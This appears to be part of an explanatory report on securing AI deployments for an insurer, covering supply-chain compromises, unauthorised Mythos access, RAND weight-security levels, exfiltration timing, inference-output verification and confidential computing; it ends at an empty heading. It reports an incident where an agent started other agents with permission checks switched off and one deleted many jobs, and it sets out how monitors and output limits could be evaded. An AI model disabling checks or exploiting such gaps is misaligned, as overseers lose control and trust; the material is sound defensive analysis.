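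In a post quoted on a security mailing list (Solar Designer, 2026), the lead maintainer of axios described how he lost control of his account. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a convincing Slack workspace with profiles of staff and other open-source developers. In a later video meeting, he saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which was the attacker's remote-control program. The first malicious version of axios went up at 00:21 UTC and stayed up until 03:15, while the attacker used the stolen account to delete users' warnings. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069, according to The Hacker News (2026).

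Claude Code depends on axios, and InfoQ warned that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code during those three hours may have received the malicious version of axios. The malicious release was unrelated to the leak of Claude Code's source on the same day.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated process for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version, axios 1.14.1. The process had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI, and a thief could have used that certificate to make malware look like ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded from the order of events that the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway and required all its Mac users to update their apps by 8 May. OpenAI blamed two settings in the process, which referred to a component by a movable label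 instead of an exact version and had no minimum age for new packages.

OpenAI began introducing a minimum package age across the company. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that another poisoned package reached two employees' computers in May, before those computers had the new settings. The malware took a limited number of credentials from code repositories that the two employees could access. Those repositories also held signing certificates, so Mac users had to update a second time.

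### Access through suppliers

An analytics or support company may hold customers' data without running any part of the product. OpenAI used Mixpanel to measure how people used its website for API customers. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had entered its systems and exported a dataset. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers among the data the attacker may have taken. The attacker got no prompts, API keys, passwords or payment details. In December, OpenAI clarified that the incident had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users.

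That data is most useful for fraud. For example, an email that uses a developer's name and correct account number could persuade them to hand over an API key. OpenAI could not tell individual customers which of their data had been taken until it received the affected dataset on 25 November, 16 days after Mixpanel discovered the breach. OpenAI has since stopped using Mixpanel.

The insurer could expose more data through a similar supplier, because analytics tools commonly record the title and address of every page a user visits. A page called "Cancer treatment claim 70412" would reveal a customer's diagnosis to the supplier. The insurer should use neutral titles, replace customer numbers with random ones, and keep analytics scripts off the page where people type their questions.

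In April 2026, outsiders reportedly reached a restricted model through a supplier's access. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, relays Bloomberg's account that a few people in a private Discord chat gained access on the day the model was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed the model's online location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, a training-data supplier.

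Mercor confirmed to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor did not answer questions about that claim. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* connects the events from LiteLLM to Mercor to Mythos.

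Some steps in that sequence are better supported than others. Anthropic told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment and had found no breach of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The details about the Discord group and its guess come from Bloomberg's reporting. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group copied the weights. It could use the model, and according to Tom's Hardware it asked only for simple jobs, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Monitoring for dangerous requests would not have caught this use, but checking which supplier accounts were calling the model might have.

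### Remedies and their costs

Narrow tool permissions are the easiest protection against prompt injection, but they make the assistant less useful. For example, Anna can't ask it to send her letter to her lawyer. She has to download the letter and send it herself, or phone the insurer. The insurer will get requests to widen the tool's permissions and should treat each proposed permission as a new way for files to leave.

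Confirming actions takes customers time. If one in ten of the 16,700 questions the assistant receives each day ended in an email, customers would have to confirm about 1,670 emails a day. People who see too many confirmations stop reading them, so the app should ask only before actions that send out personal data, move money or can't be undone. It doesn't need to ask before looking up a claim's status.

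For software packages, the insurer should use a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. PyPI warns that a list of version numbers alone is not enough, because it has no hashes to check downloads against. The insurer should also set a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore any release younger than, say, three days. This takes a line or two of configuration and would have blocked the malicious releases of both LiteLLM and axios, which the registries removed within about three hours. A cooldown works only because other people install new releases sooner and find the problems, and it won't stop malware that stays hidden for a week.

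A cooldown also delays security fixes, and a serious flaw in an inference server needs a patch within hours. Some update tools skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. The insurer can do the same if someone is available, including at weekends, to first check that a published advisory names the new version.

Separate credentials for each connection limit what one poisoned package can steal. The gateway should hold only the model credentials, with the spending caps already described, and the email tool should run as a separate small program with its own password. The process that builds and publishes the app needs an environment that the testing and scanning tools can't access. The insurer then has more credentials to replace and more programs to maintain, and an expired credential can stop the assistant at night. Short-lived credentials that the cloud platform renews automatically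 avoid much of that work.

The gateway also needs a firewall that allows connections only to the model providers and the insurer's own systems. This would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending the data it collected to the attackers' domain, provided the firewall rule listed exact names rather than accepting any name containing "litellm". A build machine is harder to close off because it has to fetch packages, and the July 2026 Hugging Face incident showed that a permitted package connection can undo an environment's isolation. The insurer can keep approved packages in its own store and let the build machine connect only to that, but someone then has to maintain the store.

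Finally, the insurer needs an inventory of its suppliers that records what data each one receives, which credentials it holds, how soon it must report a breach and how to revoke its access. The inventory should also list the software that the main suppliers depend on, as far as they will disclose it, because a package put Mercor's customers' data at risk even though they might never have installed it themselves. The first version takes weeks to compile, and it goes out of date whenever a department signs a new contract. Twice a year, staff can disable one supplier's access at a quiet time and note what stops working. If nothing does, the supplier probably doesn't need that access.

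## Preventing theft of the weight files

The insurer's main model belongs to its developer, and the weights are on the cloud company's machines, so the insurer can't guard them. It would lose little if someone copied them. The developer would lose far more, because a thief gets the result of an expensive training run for the price of running the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates the computing cost of using a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. *No one is safe* (ProtoThema, 2026) puts the investment behind today's most powerful models in the billions of dollars. A thief could also run the model without its safeguards.

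Most of the work of preventing weight theft therefore falls to the developer and the companies that host for it. The insurer still needs to understand this work because it will have secret weights of its own if it fine-tunes a model on old claims, and it may have to judge whether a supplier's security assurances are reliable.

### Where the copies are

A developer makes many copies of a model in the ordinary course of its work. The table shows a typical arrangement.

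| Where the copy is | Why it exists | Who can usually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training storage | The training program saves the weights at intervals, so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run | Training engineers, storage administrators and the programs in the training job |
| Model registry | A catalogue of finished versions, from which other systems fetch the model | Researchers, release engineers and automated build systems |
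| Staging servers | Staff test each version before release | Test engineers, evaluators and the test software |
| Inference servers | Every installation needs the full weights in memory to answer requests | The inference program, the server's administrators and anyone who breaks into it |
| Backups | The developer could lose the original to a fault or a mistake | Backup administrators and whoever holds the decryption keys |
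| Partner clouds | Customers want the model on the platform they already use | The partner's administrators and the developer's own deployment staff |

The inference servers hold the most copies of the weights. If one installation needs 16 chips and a provider runs the model on 16,000 chips, there are 1,000 complete copies in memory. These servers must also accept text from strangers, and flaws in their software can let an attacker in (see "Securing the inference server and separating its users").

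A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so securing the registry is not enough if an engineer has left the same files on a test server. RAND's advice to developers begins with reducing the number of places that hold weights. To find them, a developer can search all its storage for very large files and compare their hashes with those of known models. A converted or compressed copy has a different hash, so staff also need to check the size and owner of unexplained files. They can then delete copies nobody needs, make every remaining system fetch the weights from one registry, and have the registry log each read. Rules in the cloud account can stop anyone from creating a new copy elsewhere.

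The developer can't search a partner's storage in the same way, so it has to rely on contracts and audits, or on hardware that keeps the partner's administrators out of the model's memory (see "Encrypting the model while it runs").

For the insurer, the secret part might be an adapter of a few hundred megabytes that it trained on old claim letters. An employee could copy the file to a memory stick in seconds. The insurer should keep the adapter in one storage folder that only the inference server's identity and two named people can read.

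### The routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors (distinct methods that could bring a thief closer to obtaining a model's weights). RAND included a method if there was public evidence that someone had used it on a real system. It also included some methods that most of the experts who commented thought were likely to appear soon, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

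| Category | Number of vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the operator hasn't patched |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee; finding an exposed password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A flaw or deliberate backdoor in the login software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
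| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A flaw in machine-learning software; copying the model through its API |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a small device; an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | A malicious software package; a vendor with inside information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee; getting a spy hired |

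Some of these methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of the computer it is plugged into. Other methods exploit unpatched software. The attackers who broke into the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, and a patch for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

A developer can't make up for weak security in one category with strong security in another. For example, even the best-configured firewall doesn't stop an engineer from taking a bribe to steal the weights.

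RAND's experts also scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. For example, an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state would have a more than 80% chance (RAND, 2024).

The experts assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic security, and they counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the thief, even if several more steps remained. The 80% is therefore not a state's chance of stealing the weights. The scores are roughly the middle of the experts' opinions, not measured success rates. The experts agreed well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states.

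The scores for states may be too low. RAND notes that researchers can study only the attacks that come to light, and national-security experts told RAND that governments had never revealed the vast majority of the top-level operations the experts knew about. A state can also reuse its tools against many targets. Once it has paid to find a flaw in a common operating system, using that flaw on an AI company costs little more.

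### Five security levels

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. From SL3 up, RAND asks for several independent layers of protection, so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
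| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks on many systems at once | Multifactor login, regular updates, access logs | No number given |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; hardware security keys; outside security reviews | No number given |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through restricted software; approval by more than one person | 2 |
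| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on a completely isolated network; very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

RAND describes SL1 to SL4 systems as "likely" able to withstand their attackers. For SL5, the top level, it says only that somebody could plausibly claim this.

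The demands on the developer rise steeply after SL2, which consists mostly of good practice that many companies already follow. At SL3, researchers can no longer open the weight files directly. SL4 may require the developer to change how its data centres are built. At SL5, the developer cuts all connections between the weights and the outside world except those needed to serve users. The service may also stay down longer after a fault, because nobody may connect an outside device to investigate it.

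The experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide. A developer that implements every SL3 measure may still have overlooked a gap that a criminal could find.

Two newer documents describe how to implement parts of this scale. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls, adapted from a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, to address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them step by step in six to 12 months. A developer that follows the plan can stay connected to the internet and keep changing its software, but its staff will wait longer for access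 and have less freedom with the files.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility for SL5 that only runs trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which physically let data through in only one direction. A service that answers questions needs a path in and a path out, and separate one-way connections allow much tighter control of the outgoing path. For the most important components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the design behaves as specified.

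In 2024 RAND said SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time. It now considers an SL5 facility possible with proven technology, but is still asking others to start detailed designs and prototypes. The facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

The claims assistant would be a poor fit because its developer might want to replace the model or add a safeguard in the same week, and fixed software makes both slow. The restrictions are easier to accept for a government that wants to run one very dangerous model for a small group of people.

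### People and programs with authorised access

An employee with permission to read the weights doesn't need to break in to steal them. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk but disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

The number of people who work with the weights matters less if they use a restricted interface. For example, to fine-tune a model without one, a researcher copies the weights to a machine they control and runs their own program. With one, they submit the training data and settings to a service, which loads the weights, runs the job, saves the new version in the registry and returns only the test scores. The researcher can do most of their work without having a copy of the weights. This protection fails if researchers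 can submit any program, because the program could read the weights itself. The service therefore has to offer a small set of operations and check any other request.

Anthropic uses ten controls to protect its weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report. The easiest way to see what the controls do is to follow a thief who has an engineer's password.

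1. The password alone fails, because the engineer's account also needs a hardware security key, and the login must come from an approved device.
2. If the thief takes over the engineer's own laptop, both checks may pass. A list of permitted programs can still stop the thief's tools from running, and privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour.
3. The thief asks for the weights. A second employee has to approve the request, and the system rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations.
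4. If the thief gets through anyway, the division of the network into segments limits which machines they can reach, and storage rules prevent them from saving a copy in an unapproved place.
5. Central monitoring looks for unusual behaviour, while a limit on outbound traffic slows the copying.

Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed them from the public version, which doesn't identify the six. An outsider can tell that the company has thought about each step, but not how well the steps work.

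Anthropic's security standard for its current models, ASL-3, has a similar name to RAND's SL3 but a narrower scope. Until May 2025, it explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic then excluded both sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised. The change could be honest, since a company shouldn't promise protection it can't provide. But the standard's scope now depends heavily on who counts as "sophisticated". A reader of the policy can't easily tell whether it covers theft by an experienced engineer at a partner cloud company, who is the kind of person who could copy the weights.

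The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a later version of the policy goes further, recommending that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and naming RAND's SL4.

AI agents increasingly have the same access as employees. In one incident that ai.rud.is summarises, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic was not logging the employee's AI use or monitoring the agents, so it discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted the jobs was trying to delete its own, but has no record to confirm this.

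Nothing suggests that the agents touched any weights, but they showed that a program can gain an insider's access without anyone deciding to grant it. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, though it still doesn't monitor all use on sensitive machines. A developer should give each agent its own identity, without permission to read weights, instead of letting it use an employee's identity.

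### How long it takes to copy a model

Weights are unusual among secrets because they are so large. A thief can memorise a password or photograph a design, but has to move hundreds of gigabytes to steal a leading model. If the developer limits how much data can leave, the theft takes longer:

days to copy = compressed weight size ÷ usable outbound volume per day

Under a limit of 1,000 GB a day, copying out 1 TB of weights would take one day. That limit averages 93 megabits per second, about the speed of a home internet connection, whereas a 100-gigabit data-centre line could move the same files in 80 seconds.

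The claims assistant outputs 25 million tokens a day, or 100 MB of text at about four bytes per token. At that rate, it would take 10,000 days, or more than 27 years, to output 1 TB.

Both answers assume that the thief uses the full allowance every day without being noticed, and that the file can't leave any other way, such as over a backup connection or on a stolen disk. They also assume that the limit covers all the servers together, since a thief who controls ten servers with separate limits can take a tenth of the file from each. Finally, they assume that a device outside the thief's control enforces the limit, because a thief who runs code on the inference server could switch off a limit set there.

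The 27-year estimate is also too long for a real model provider, which serves far more than one insurer. Ten thousand customers of the same size would need 1,000 GB a day. Formatting can also increase the amount of data leaving the server. If the server streams every token separately with 200 bytes of labels and punctuation around it, the assistant's 100 MB a day becomes about 5 GB, and the theft could take 200 days if a thief could use all of it. The provider can avoid this by having a separate machine replace the server's formatting with its own.

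*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that attackers could compress a model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, which could shorten a theft from months to days. Such strong compression is practical because a thief only has to unpack the files once and can do it slowly, whereas a server running inference has to read the compressed weights quickly for every token.

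| What the thief has to move | At 1,000 GB a day | At 100 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, uncompressed | 1 day | 10,000 days |
| 62.5 GB, compressed 16 times | 1.5 hours | 625 days |
| 10 GB, compressed 100 times | 14 minutes | 100 days |

The table is a pessimistic calculation for a model stored at 8 bits per parameter. A compression factor measured from 16-bit files would be half as large for this model, because storing it at 8 bits has already halved its size.

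A developer can also use the formula in reverse to set a daily output limit. If it expects to detect an intruder within 30 days and its uncompressed weights take up 1 TB, it could allow about 33 GB of output a day. If the thief can compress the files to 10 GB, the limit falls to 333 MB a day, enough for only three customers like the insurer. Thirty days may also be optimistic, since RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

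RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work. Others thought they would severely harm legitimate use without stopping a thief. Anthropic sides with the first group. In an announcement reproduced by AI for Less Suffering, it says that limits on outbound traffic make the size of the weights an advantage for the defender.

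The limits seem most useful for systems that should send out very little, such as training storage and backups. A registry that normally sends weights only to known inference servers does not need to send even 1 GB to the internet, so its firewall can block such connections completely. On a busy inference server, the limit has to be high enough for customers' answers, so the developer needs another protection there. The limits barely protect an insurer's 500 MB adapter, which a thief could copy out in 43 seconds under the 1,000 GB limit.

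### Checking what the inference server sends

An attacker who controls an inference server could send stolen data out in its answers, because a firewall can count the bytes in an answer but can't tell whether the model produced them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) proposes checking the answers by recomputing some of them.

This is possible because the randomness in a model's output can be reproduced. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers. Those numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. A second machine with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed should therefore pick nearly the same tokens.

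1. The server generates an answer with a seed that it can't freely choose.
2. A separate system records the prompt, the seed and the answer before the answer leaves.
3. A trusted machine picks some of the answers at random. The inference server doesn't know which.
4. The trusted machine runs the model on each selected prompt and answer, and calculates which token the seed should have produced at each position.
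5. It flags tokens that differ by more than ordinary calculation errors can explain.

The last step, comparing the tokens, is the hardest because the same calculation can give slightly different results. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and they may add the same numbers in a different order on another machine or when other requests arrive at the same time. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, so even an uncompromised server will sometimes fail an exact comparison. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how large these differences normally are and accept a token if a difference of that size could have produced it.

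The researchers tested the check on open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reduced the information an attacker could send out to less than 0.5% of what would otherwise be possible, so a theft that took one day would take more than 200. These models are small compared with the trillion-parameter systems that a state would most want to steal. Larger installations also spread each calculation over more chips, so a developer would have to measure the normal differences again on its own machines.

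Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the trusted machine already has the whole answer and can process all the tokens together instead of one after another. It also doesn't need to check every answer. If it checks a random 1% of answers and can recognise an altered one, an attacker who alters 1,000 answers has about a 0.004% chance of going undetected.

Investigating false alarms could cost more than the computing. Suppose the developer checks 1% of the claims assistant's output, or 250,000 tokens a day, and the check wrongly flags one token in 10,000. That produces 25 false alarms a day from one customer, or 250,000 for a provider with 10,000 such customers. Staff couldn't investigate them one by one, so the system would have to look for servers that cause noticeably more alarms than the rest.

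The method also depends on conditions it can't check. The trusted machine must have the right weights and be free of attackers, and because it holds a full copy of the model, it is one more place to guard. The record of prompts and answers must be complete. The developer must also close or limit every other route out of the server, because an attacker could send the weights through an unmonitored connection instead of through the answers. Normal variation between machines still lets an attacker hide a little data in the answers, so the check slows this kind of theft but doesn't rule it out.

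Compressing the weights shortens the time needed to steal them. If a provider sends out 1,000 GB of text a day and verification leaves 0.5% of it usable to a thief, the thief can take 5 GB a day. At that rate, stealing the full 1 TB of weights would take 200 days. Compressed to 62.5 GB, they would take 12.5 days, and compressed to 10 GB, two days. Verification is therefore best combined with an output limit for each installation and monitoring that detects the break-in itself.

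### How well the leading developers are protected

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a state such as China. Gupta also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who thought the companies could do a lot more and should be required to.

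Neither company disputed the rating in the replies ProtoThema describes. Anthropic agreed that defending against advanced state hackers would take more investment, and said protecting the most powerful models is a matter of national security that requires companies and government to cooperate. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

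The report is believable despite its anonymous sources because it fits what was already public. Some months earlier, attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* had judged the leading companies broadly equivalent to SL3. According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August risk report, the company's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading developer could currently stop such insiders or states.

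The developers therefore can't offer much assurance against a determined state, and a customer shouldn't read "ASL-3" or "several layers" as a promise of that protection. This doesn't mean that a state has stolen the weights. A rating describes which attackers a company could probably withstand, and both companies may have been lucky or may have better defences at some points than the overall level suggests.

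Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, for three reasons. It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to try. It also expects models to improve attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. Finally, as developers check customers more carefully and make models harder to copy through the API, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

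The August report adds details about what appears to be the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview described in "Securing the connections to tools, gateways and suppliers". Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, which gave them access to the model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had accessed the weights.

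### Whether stronger security is worth slower research

The argument for going beyond SL3 is strongest for the most capable models. A state that stole one could use it for attacks without the model's safeguards, and would save years of work and much of the training cost. According to Gupta, officials have said that OpenAI and Anthropic have software that can break some encryption standards. US authorities called the risk neither immediate nor widespread, but a model with that ability would be an obvious target for theft.

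The objection to isolation, tighter supply chain controls and restricted access is that they all slow research. If 300 researchers each spend 20 minutes a day waiting for approvals, their employer loses 100 working hours a day, or the full-time work of more than 12 people. Isolation could cause much longer delays, because researchers would have to wait for someone to inspect and bring in every new software library. If only one company accepts these delays, it may fall behind its competitors. Supporters of faster development can also argue that being ahead is a form of protection, since a stolen model soon becomes outdated.

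Developing models quickly protects a developer's lead only if rivals can't keep stealing them. If the developer's security is weak, a rival may steal each new model soon after it is trained and never fall far behind.

Measures also differ a lot in how much they slow research. Deleting forgotten copies hardly affects it. Restricted interfaces slow some work but let far more people use a model safely than a ban on access would. RAND estimates that reaching SL3 takes six to 12 months, so a company with billions of dollars to spend probably has little excuse for remaining below it. In 2024, RAND had already called its most urgent measures feasible within a year.

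Applying SL4 or SL5 to every model is harder to justify. A developer could protect ordinary models at SL3 and put only its most dangerous one in an isolated facility, with a small group of researchers who accept the delays. Governments would have to help, as Rosen argues, because they have classified intelligence about what foreign hackers can do. If they also set the same minimum security level for every leading developer, as Neuberger's remark implies, no company would fall behind its competitors by being the first to slow down.

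## Encrypting the model while it runs

A developer can encrypt its weight files on disk, and a customer can encrypt a prompt on its way to the server, but the server has to decrypt both before the model can answer. From then on, an administrator or an intruder can copy them from memory. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers, would close this gap, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) it isn't yet mature enough for models of this size. (Pattern Labs, a security company, now calls itself Irregular.)

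Confidential computing lets the chip work on readable values but hides them from everyone else. The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the hardware blocks even the machine's operating system from accessing. Debugging tools don't work inside it. The hardware can also sign a report of what software is running there. Checking that report before sending the server any secret is called attestation.

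### From encrypted files to the first answer

Suppose a regulator forbids the insurer from sending medical records to another company, and a developer agrees to install its proprietary model in the insurer's building. The developer has to assume that the insurer's administrators might try to copy the weights. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its reference design covers this case, and its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the order of events. The description below follows that order and adds a few details from Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

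1. The developer builds an image of a virtual machine that contains an operating system and the inference program, and signs it. It encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service, with a rule that states which software and hardware may receive it.
2. The insurer's staff switch on the confidential mode of the processor and the GPUs, and start the image. From then on the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so an administrator who copies that memory gets unreadable data.
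3. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures the software by computing a hash of each piece, from the firmware up.
4. A verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The virtual machine collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU and ties them to the nonce, so nobody can record a good report and send it again later.
5. The verifier compares the reports with the expected values. It rejects unknown software, unexpected firmware, revoked certificates and switched-off security features.
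6. The key service encrypts the key so that only this virtual machine can open it, then sends it. The insurer's network carries the message but can't reveal its contents.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the destination, a region of the GPU's own memory that hardware firewalls close to the host.
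8. The insurer's backend asks for a report too. If the report is good, the backend encrypts its question with a key from the report, and only the software inside the virtual machine can decrypt it. Google Cloud offers a similar encrypted session between a client app and a protected inference server.

"Encrypted while it runs" is slightly misleading, because the GPU has to work on unencrypted numbers in step 7. The encryption covers the processor's memory and the connection between the chips. Inside the GPU, the firewalls provide most of the protection.

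### Who checks what

The three parties involved don't have to trust each other. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that the host also has reason to distrust the developer, whose image could contain malicious code.

| Party | What it decides | What it should check | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Which software and hardware may receive the key | The reports from the processor and GPU, before the key leaves | The insurer's prompts and the model's answers |
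| The insurer, as owner of the data | What data goes in, where answers go and what the logs keep | That the server runs the agreed software and that this software doesn't save or send prompts | The weights and their key |
| The host (here the insurer's own IT staff) | Firmware, network, storage and when the machine runs | That the virtual machine can't reach the host's other systems | The weights, their key and the contents of protected memory |

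A report may show the insurer that the server is running software with a certain hash, but the insurer can't tell from the hash what the software does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to read the protected program's source code and build it themselves with a process that always produces the same file. If the insurer's own build has the same hash as the running program, the insurer knows that the program was built from the code it reviewed.

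Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says that the parties can normally agree on signed files, network paths and logging rules without an unrestricted review of each other's code, though some sensitive deployments may still need one. It also says that the design does not protect against a malicious image from the model's provider. An insurer that accepts the image without inspecting it is therefore trusting the developer with its prompts. If the insurer runs the image in its own building, it can at least block every outbound connection except the one to the key service, which leaves a malicious image very few ways to send anything out.

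Where the key service runs matters just as much. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that keeps its encrypted weights and its key in the same cloud account. A thief who gains administrator access to the account can add their own machine to the release rule and decrypt the weights without attacking the protected hardware. A cloud company that runs both the key service and the servers could do the same. The developer can instead run the key service on its own machines, but building a secure one and checking the reports correctly is difficult.

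The developer also needs to remove outdated hashes from the release rule regularly. If the developer replaces an image because of a security flaw but leaves the old hash in the rule, an attacker can start the old image, exploit the flaw and receive the key.

### Hiding the weights and hiding the prompts

The same hardware can hide the weights from the host or users' data from the model's provider. A service may do one without the other, and "confidential inference" can refer to either.

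If a developer runs its model in a cloud company's data centre and decrypts the weights only in protected memory, the cloud company can't read the weights. But if the encrypted connection from the insurer ends at an ordinary web server, which passes the text on to the protected machine, whoever runs that web server can read every prompt. To hide the prompts, the connection has to end inside the protected area. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* applies the same requirement to every component that handles readable prompts, answers or cached results. These can include the gateway, the safety classifiers and the logging software.

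Hiding prompts from the developer also conflicts with some of its safeguards. If the developer's staff investigate jailbreaks by reading stored conversations, it can't promise that nobody there can read them. Automatic checks are easier to reconcile with privacy because they can run inside the protected area. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) suggests that the protected program could run only requests signed by a safety classifier.

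Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-documented service for hiding users' data from its own operator. It handles requests that are too demanding for a model on the user's Apple device. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* states that the servers must use personal data only to fulfil the request. Apple also says that the servers have no remote command line or interactive debugging, which an administrator would normally expect (quoted in Gruber, 2024).

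According to Apple's text, which ComputerBase reproduces, the phone encrypts the key to each request only for servers whose measured software matches a release in a public log, and nobody can remove a release from that log without detection. If Apple wrote a version that saved users' questions, phones would not send requests to servers running it until Apple had added it to the log, where outside researchers could find it. This protection depends on someone inspecting the logged software, and Apple alone decides which software its devices accept.

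In June 2026 Apple began running part of the service in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a combination of Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Besides using protected hardware, Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the service and requires proof from at least two manufacturers' chips for components that could leak users' data. The program that first reads each request runs separately from the rest, and the keys are in their own virtual machine. Apple promised to publish all the software for inspection, but said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that the service will handle complex reasoning and tool use.

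Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* (2025) describes a comparable service for WhatsApp that runs on protected AMD and Nvidia hardware. Google's version, Private AI Compute, offered less proof at first. Google said that an external auditor had validated the design of the first release and that outsiders would be able to verify more later. A service's privacy promises can also change as the product grows. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that Google intends to add memory on the server, so a user's data would no longer disappear after each answer.

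The claims assistant can't use Apple's arrangement in full. The insurer's backend has to read a customer's question to check the claim number and run the document search, so the encrypted session has to start at the backend rather than the phone. The session would hide the question from the cloud company and the developer but not from the insurer, which already has the claim file.

### What stays exposed

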